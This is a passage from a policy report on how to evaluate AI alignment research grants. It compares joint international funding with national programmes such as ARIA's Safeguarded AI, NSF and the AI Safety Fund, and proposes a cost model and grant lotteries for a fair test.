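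The three projects that UK AISI highlighted in February will be ready to judge at different times. Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser is supposed to produce training outcomes that follow a known probability distribution. They can check this by training the same model many times and comparing the results with the prediction, so a clear answer could come in 2027. If the prediction holds only for small models, the project will have produced interesting physics but little progress on alignment.

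LawZero's project will take longer to assess because it involves several claims. Its "Scientist AI" tracks where information came from and how reliable it is, to help the model separate fact from opinion. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. An evaluator could plant errors in that reasoning and in the reasoning of an ordinary model of similar ability, then compare how many errors people find in each. Establishing that the checking component has no hidden aims would be much harder, and that is the claim that matters most for very capable systems.

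Bergemann and Morris may prove theorems within a year or two, but economic theory can be published long before anyone uses it. An evaluator who finds no adoption in 2028 could therefore be wrong to call the project a failure. Their work includes designing AI systems that deliberately forget some of what they learn about a user, and the first sign of success might be an engineer at an AI company testing the idea on a real product.

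Until about 2029, nobody will be able to say much about whether newcomers stay in alignment research. But UK AISI should record now which grantees had never worked on alignment before their grants, because by then many of them will have published on it for three years and it will be hard to work out who was new.

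## Comparing joint programmes with grants made by one country

A joint programme can produce useful research and still be a poor choice if the governments would have achieved more by spending their shares on their own grants. Nobody seems to have run a joint and a national alignment programme on the same terms, so the comparison has to rely on evidence from other fields and some explicit guesses.

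### Safety grants without a partner government

Four programmes show what a government or private funder can do without an ally. The US science agency NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on the safety of systems that learn from data. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) limited applications to institutions in the United States and offered grants of up to $1.5 million for up to four years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme. NSF refused to consider work that improved safety mainly by raising ordinary performance, so it was already trying to keep out capability work. It also excluded research on defending AI against attackers, which would have ruled out most work on jailbreaks. Only two of the 11 first-round projects that NSF describes are mainly about generative AI. The others deal with robots, vehicles,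 power systems and general methods.

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants were smaller and quicker. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, researchers had six weeks from 15 October 2024 to apply, and the first grants were due in February 2025. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice to applicants from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, gives the length of the grants as 12 months. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes two of the 20 funded projects. One team is working out how to test and certify AI agents that send emails or make bank payments, and the other is studying how AI could help people with difficult personal decisions.

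Safeguarded AI, run by the British research agency ARIA, is the largest of the four. It aims to let AI agents produce software and control systems with mathematical proofs of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. ARIA says it has also chosen six teams to study the social side of the technology. It has chosen nine to apply the technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the 2026 cybersecurity call, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software, more than ten times the largest Systemic AI Safety Grant.

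Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic funders set up the private AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Its first grants were by invitation and funded work on ways to test advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In the second round, it chose 11 of more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

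| Programme | Budget | Awards | Time from deadline to decision | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m planned | 11 in the first round, worth $10.9m | About 4 months planned | Closed to applications |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m, including £4m for the first phase | 20, of up to £200,000 each | About 2 months planned | First grants due to have ended in early 2026 |
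| Safeguarded AI | £59m | At least 37 teams | More than 4 months for the 2026 cybersecurity call | Runs until the end of 2027 |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10m | 11 in the second round, worth more than $5m | 11 months | Spending the remainder on narrow projects |

A programme with no partner government can still be slow. The AI Safety Fund's second call closed in January 2025, but the fund didn't announce the winners until December. The Alignment Project, which has many backers, took about five months. The institute that ran the AI Safety Fund said in June that it was closing, and *AI Safety Fund* records that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, then took over.

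A national programme can change course more easily than a joint one. ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of Safeguarded AI's budget, for one organisation to develop specialised AI for the programme, and was running a competition to choose it. In the first phase, ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. By November 2025, commercial models were improving so fast that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, thought that probably no team would deserve the money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that a colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately and the chief executive agreed in a single call. ARIA moved the money to mathematical tools that any AI model can use. A foundation like BIRD would have needed officials from two countries to agree, and each might have favoured a particular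 team.

The programme also dropped its aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", software that checks the AI's plans against a safety guarantee. One country could not achieve this alone. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. A joint programme might not have secured agreement either, but its governments would have had a regular reason to discuss it.

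None of the four programmes appears to have a published evaluation of its results. Only individual papers are easy to find. For example, Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by two ARIA grantees, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining proofs that the parts of a system are stable into a proof that the whole system is. Ammann doesn't say whether ARIA paid for it. Even with full records, the programmes would be hard to compare with the Alignment Project, because a study of power grids and a study of deceptive chatbots would differ in much more than their funding.

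### Studies with comparison groups

Eurostars, a European programme for small companies that do research, provides the most rigorous evidence on joint funding. Reviewers rank all the projects on one list, but each country pays only for its own companies. A Danish and Dutch project can therefore be refused because Denmark has spent its budget, while a lower-ranked project from two other countries gets a grant. Hünermund and Czarnitzki (2019), in *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, used this rule as a natural experiment. Whether a project's countries still had money was partly luck, so they could compare funded companies with similar ones that were refused.

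On average, the grants had no effect on jobs or sales growth, though they did help companies with high-quality projects. Hünermund and Czarnitzki estimated that the programme would have led to 53% more jobs and 48% higher sales if the countries had put their money in a common pot and funded the best projects regardless of nationality. The gain is uncertain, but it is large in both versions of the paper. The earlier version, *Estimating the Local Average Treatment Effect of R&D Subsidies* (Hünermund and Czarnitzki, 2016), put the saving in cost per job at 27%, which is equivalent to about 37% more jobs for the same money.

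This result is a reason for allies to be cautious about parallel national grants, which are quick to set up but can leave good projects unfunded because a country needed to fund them has run out of money. The study doesn't show whether allies should have a joint programme at all, because it compares a joint grant with no grant rather than with a national grant, and companies' sales are a poor measure of alignment research.

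National grants can also achieve less than their funders expect. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) examined applications for standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. It compared applicants with similar review scores on either side of the funding line. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to many of the unsuccessful applicants finding money elsewhere. A fund that took credit for all of its grantees' papers would have overstated its effect many times over.

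The UK's Fund for International Collaboration is closer in form to a joint alignment programme, but the evidence on it is weaker. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, spent £160 million on 37 programmes with funders in 26 countries, and the partners added £211 million. Rosemberg and Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of the Fund for International Collaboration (FIC)*, surveyed both successful and unsuccessful applicants but state that this is not a quasi-experiment. They decided against comparing the fund with national programmes because those differ too much in scope.

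| Average number per respondent | Funded (176 people) | Rejected (68) | Rejected but continued anyway (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New databases, models or tools | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| New or improved products, processes or services | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Patents filed | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The funded teams did better than the rejected teams as a whole, but the rejected teams that carried on produced almost twice as many databases, models and tools as the funded ones. The 24 people who carried on probably had unusually strong projects or good connections, so their results don't show that a grant does harm. An evaluator's choice of comparison group can therefore change whether funded teams appear to do better or worse.

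Self-assessments have the same weakness. Funded researchers rated their ability to work in international teams as 3.4 out of 5 at the time they applied and 4.3 afterwards, while rejected applicants went from 4.1 to 4.2. The evaluators treat the larger rise as a benefit of the fund, but the two groups ended up with almost the same rating. The funded researchers were also rating their earlier ability from memory, years later, and may have remembered themselves as less capable than they were.

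The evidence on lasting partnerships is somewhat better. About 74% of participants in finished projects continued working with their foreign partners, compared with 43% of rejected applicants, although the evaluators asked the two groups at different times. A government that mainly wants lasting links between researchers could reasonably find this somewhat encouraging.

The figures for papers are less encouraging. FIC grants produced 13.69 papers per £1 million of UK money, and other UKRI grants with partners in the same countries produced 13.70. If the partners' £211 million had helped British researchers produce many more papers, FIC's figure should have been clearly higher. Foreign teams may have reported some papers only to their own funders, and the other UKRI grants may also have attracted foreign money, so this doesn't prove that the partners' money added nothing. But a government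 can't assume that doubling the budget with an ally's money will double the research.

### Why international papers get more citations

Supporters of joint funding often point out that papers with authors in several countries receive more citations. Rosemberg and Brown report citation scores for 2014 to 2018 in which 1.0 is the world average for similar papers. Papers with a British author scored 1.3 overall, and those that also had a foreign author scored 1.7.

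The difference could arise even if collaboration had no effect. Suppose that a fifth of researchers are outstanding and their papers always score 3.0, while everyone else's always score 1.0. The outstanding researchers know more people abroad, so they have foreign co-authors on 60% of their papers, compared with 20% for everyone else. If everyone writes the same number of papers, the international papers will average about 1.9 and the purely domestic ones about 1.2. A foreign co-author never improves a paper in this example, and the gap appears only because the outstanding researchers write a larger share of the international papers.

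International teams may also have bigger budgets, and their papers reach more of the authors' colleagues, who may cite them whatever their quality. Even if international collaboration does improve research, a joint fund should be credited only with the collaborations it caused. Before FIC, the researchers it funded already had co-authors in its priority countries on 38.7% of their UKRI-funded papers. The share rose to 57.0% on FIC-funded papers, which suggests that the money encouraged collaboration, but many of those partnerships would probably have existed anyway.

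FIC's early papers scored 1.9, close to the 1.8 for all UKRI-funded papers in the earlier period and below the 2.2 for UKRI papers with authors in the same priority countries. This is weak evidence because the years differ and most of FIC's papers are too recent to count, but it gives no reason to expect joint funding to produce much better research than ordinary competitive grants.

### Research gained per domestic dollar

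A government deciding between the two needs to know how much research it gets for each dollar of its own. A simple model for a joint programme is:

research per domestic dollar = (1 − a) × q × [1 + r(1 − f)]

Here a is the share of money spent on administration, and q is the quality of the research compared with a national programme's. The partner contributes r dollars for each domestic dollar, and f is the share of the partner's money that would have paid for similar work anyway. In the model, the partner's research is worth as much to the home country as its own, which is reasonable for published safety methods but would be wrong for commercial products.

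The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a joint programme spends 15% of its budget on administration because two governments have to agree on everything, and its research quality is 0.9, relative to 1 for a national programme, because some teams choose a weaker partner to qualify. The partner country matches every dollar, but half of its money would have gone to similar research anyway, so each dollar brings in 50 cents of new funding. The value per dollar the first country spends is then 0.85 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.15. A national programme with 8% administration gives 0.92, so the joint programme is about a quarter better.

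The table changes one input at a time. The last column gives the value at which the two programmes are equal.

| Input | Starting value | Result with a worse value | Result with a better value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration (a) | 0.15 | 1.01 if a is 0.25 | 1.24 if a is 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Quality (q) | 0.9 | 0.89 if q is 0.7 | 1.40 if q is 1.1 | 0.72 |
| Partner money (r) | 1.0 | 0.80 if r is 0.1 | 1.26 if r is 1.3 | 0.41 |
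| Partner money that would have funded similar work (f) | 0.5 | 0.84 if f is 0.9 | 1.45 if f is 0.1 | 0.80 |

Over these ranges, f matters most and administration matters least, although officials probably complain about administration most. With these values for administration and quality, the joint programme does worse than grants made by one country once f exceeds about 0.80. It does better if each domestic dollar brings in at least 20 cents that the partner would not otherwise have spent on similar research.

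That threshold is slightly too high, which favours joint programmes. The formula leaves out the partner money that would have funded similar work anyway, but that money now also goes through the joint programme, where administration costs are higher and quality is lower. If the partner could have spent it as efficiently as the home country spends its own, the break-even value of f falls from 0.80 to about 0.66.

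FIC's partners contributed about £1.32 for each British pound, so r can exceed 1 in practice. Nobody has measured f for any of these programmes. The closest evidence is that 60% of FIC's rejected applicants still hadn't been able to continue their projects a year later, which implies that about 40% had. But f depends on what a foreign government would have done with its budget, not on what researchers do without a grant.

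The Alignment Project shows why r can mislead on its own. Canada contributed about £0.55 million and others contributed more than £26 million, so r is about 48 for Canada. The others would have contributed almost all of that money without Canada, so f is close to 1. Canada passes the 20-cent test if its contribution prompted others to spend only about £110,000 more, but it isn't obvious that it did.

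For Britain, Canada's £0.55 million is the part of the funding that might be new. Even if Canada would otherwise have spent nothing on alignment, its contribution would pass the test by itself only if Britain contributed less than about £2.7 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pass much more easily, but a purely national fund could accept that money too. The financial case for bringing in allied governments therefore depends on much larger contributions than Canada's.

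If a partner provides access to an unreleased model, q could rise far above 1 for projects that need it, and the joint programme could outperform grants made by one country even with no extra money. For that to happen with 15% administration and r at zero, q would have to be at least 1.08.

### National programmes that accept foreigners

A government can also pay researchers abroad through its own programme. ARIA normally expects more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, but makes exceptions when it thinks foreign work will increase a programme's overall impact. Teams in Pisa and Tallinn lead three of the 22 theory projects in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

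UKRI has been more restrictive. According to its *Review of the international co-investigator policy 2023* (2024), three of its research councils let British grants pay foreign co-investigators, usually up to 30% of a project's full cost. In January 2026, a UKRI-wide policy still limited the amount. On a £500,000 project, a 30% cap would allow £150,000 for a mathematician in Toronto, which is too little for an equal partnership between two laboratories. However, the councils could raise or remove the cap for calls with an international focus.

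An open national programme can choose the best people without making anyone find a foreign partner. Suppose this raises quality to 1.1 and checking foreign institutions raises administration to 10%. The programme then produces 0.99 units of research per domestic dollar without any partner money, compared with 0.92 for a closed one. The joint programme in the example still produces more, at 1.15, but it now falls behind the open one once f exceeds about 0.71.

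When one country opens its grants to foreign researchers, its taxpayers pay for other countries' researchers while those countries pay nothing. This matters less for published alignment research, because the funding country can use a method wherever its author lives. A more serious problem is that an ally might cut its own safety budget once its best researchers had British or American grants. An open programme also gives the ally no reason to share sensitive findings or access to models, so the funding government would need a separate agreement for that, like the one between the British and Canadian institutes.

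ARIA charges a small royalty when someone transfers technology it funded to an organisation outside the UK, or when a foreign grantee sells that technology. This reassures taxpayers that Britain will share in any profits, but a safety method given away for free would earn no royalties.

### A fair test

A government could replace some of these guesses with evidence by choosing some of its grants at random. Reviewers are good at spotting excellent and hopeless proposals but much worse at ranking those in between. Suppose a fund receives 300 proposals, and its panel agrees that 30 are excellent and 190 aren't good enough. The panel can't reliably rank the other 80, and the fund has money for 40 of them. It could fund the 30 excellent projects as usual and draw lots among the 80.

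Chance alone would then determine which 40 teams won and which 40 lost. The fund would follow both groups for two or three years and compare how many teams in each produced a result that an outside team could replicate, and how many produced one that developers used. If 20% of the losers succeeded, a lottery of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50% among the winners. Detecting an increase to 40% with the same probability would take about 80 teams in each group, so small funds would need to combine several rounds.

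This first lottery would measure what a grant achieves. To compare joint with national grants, the fund would need a second lottery among winning teams that have a foreign partner in mind but could manage without one. Every team would receive the same domestic grant for work at home, and for half of them, chosen by lottery, the ally would also pay for the partner's work. The evaluators could then compare what each group produced per domestic dollar. They should leave out teams that can't do their project without a partner, since a domestic grant alone would be useless to them, so the result would not apply to projects of that kind.

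Because f depends on governments' budgets, a lottery between projects can't measure it. The partners could instead estimate it by publishing their planned spending on safety research before they sign an agreement. Suppose an ally planned to spend £10 million on its own programme, then joined and spent £5 million jointly and £7 million at home. Its total rose by £2 million, so the other £3 million of its joint contribution replaced safety research it would have funded anyway, and f is 0.6. This estimate would be rough, since governments' plans change for many reasons and an ally might understate its plans to look generous, but it would be better than a guess.

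The lottery would choose only among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. The panel would still reject weak proposals and fund outstanding ones, and the total number of grants would stay the same. Applicants may object that a lottery is an unfair way to treat months of work, but a committee's choice among such proposals is also partly random and, unlike a lottery, produces no useful evidence.

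A fund that can't accept random selection could compare projects just above and just below its funding line. This doesn't change who gets a grant, but the panel has to fix its scores before anyone knows where the money will run out, because otherwise members may move a favourite up the list. The sample will also be small, because only projects close to the line are similar enough to compare. Allies who keep separate national budgets could also copy the Eurostars study by using cases in which one country's money ran out first.

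Both designs depend on keeping in touch with rejected applicants, who have little reason to help. Only 14% of the people approached by FIC's evaluators responded to the final surveys. A fund could pay rejected applicants a small fee for a yearly update and check public records for those who don't reply. It should also ask whether they found other funding, since the study of American health grants suggests that many will. The comparison will still miss some benefits, because rejected teams can read the winners' papers and build on them.

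UK AISI could try a rough comparison of funded and unfunded teams now. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 teams that it didn't fund. If the institute kept the panel's scores, it could compare the highest-scoring of these with the lowest-scoring of the 60 grant winners. Many of the unfunded teams have had most of a year to look for other money, so asking which of them went ahead anyway would give a first estimate of how much research depended on the grants.
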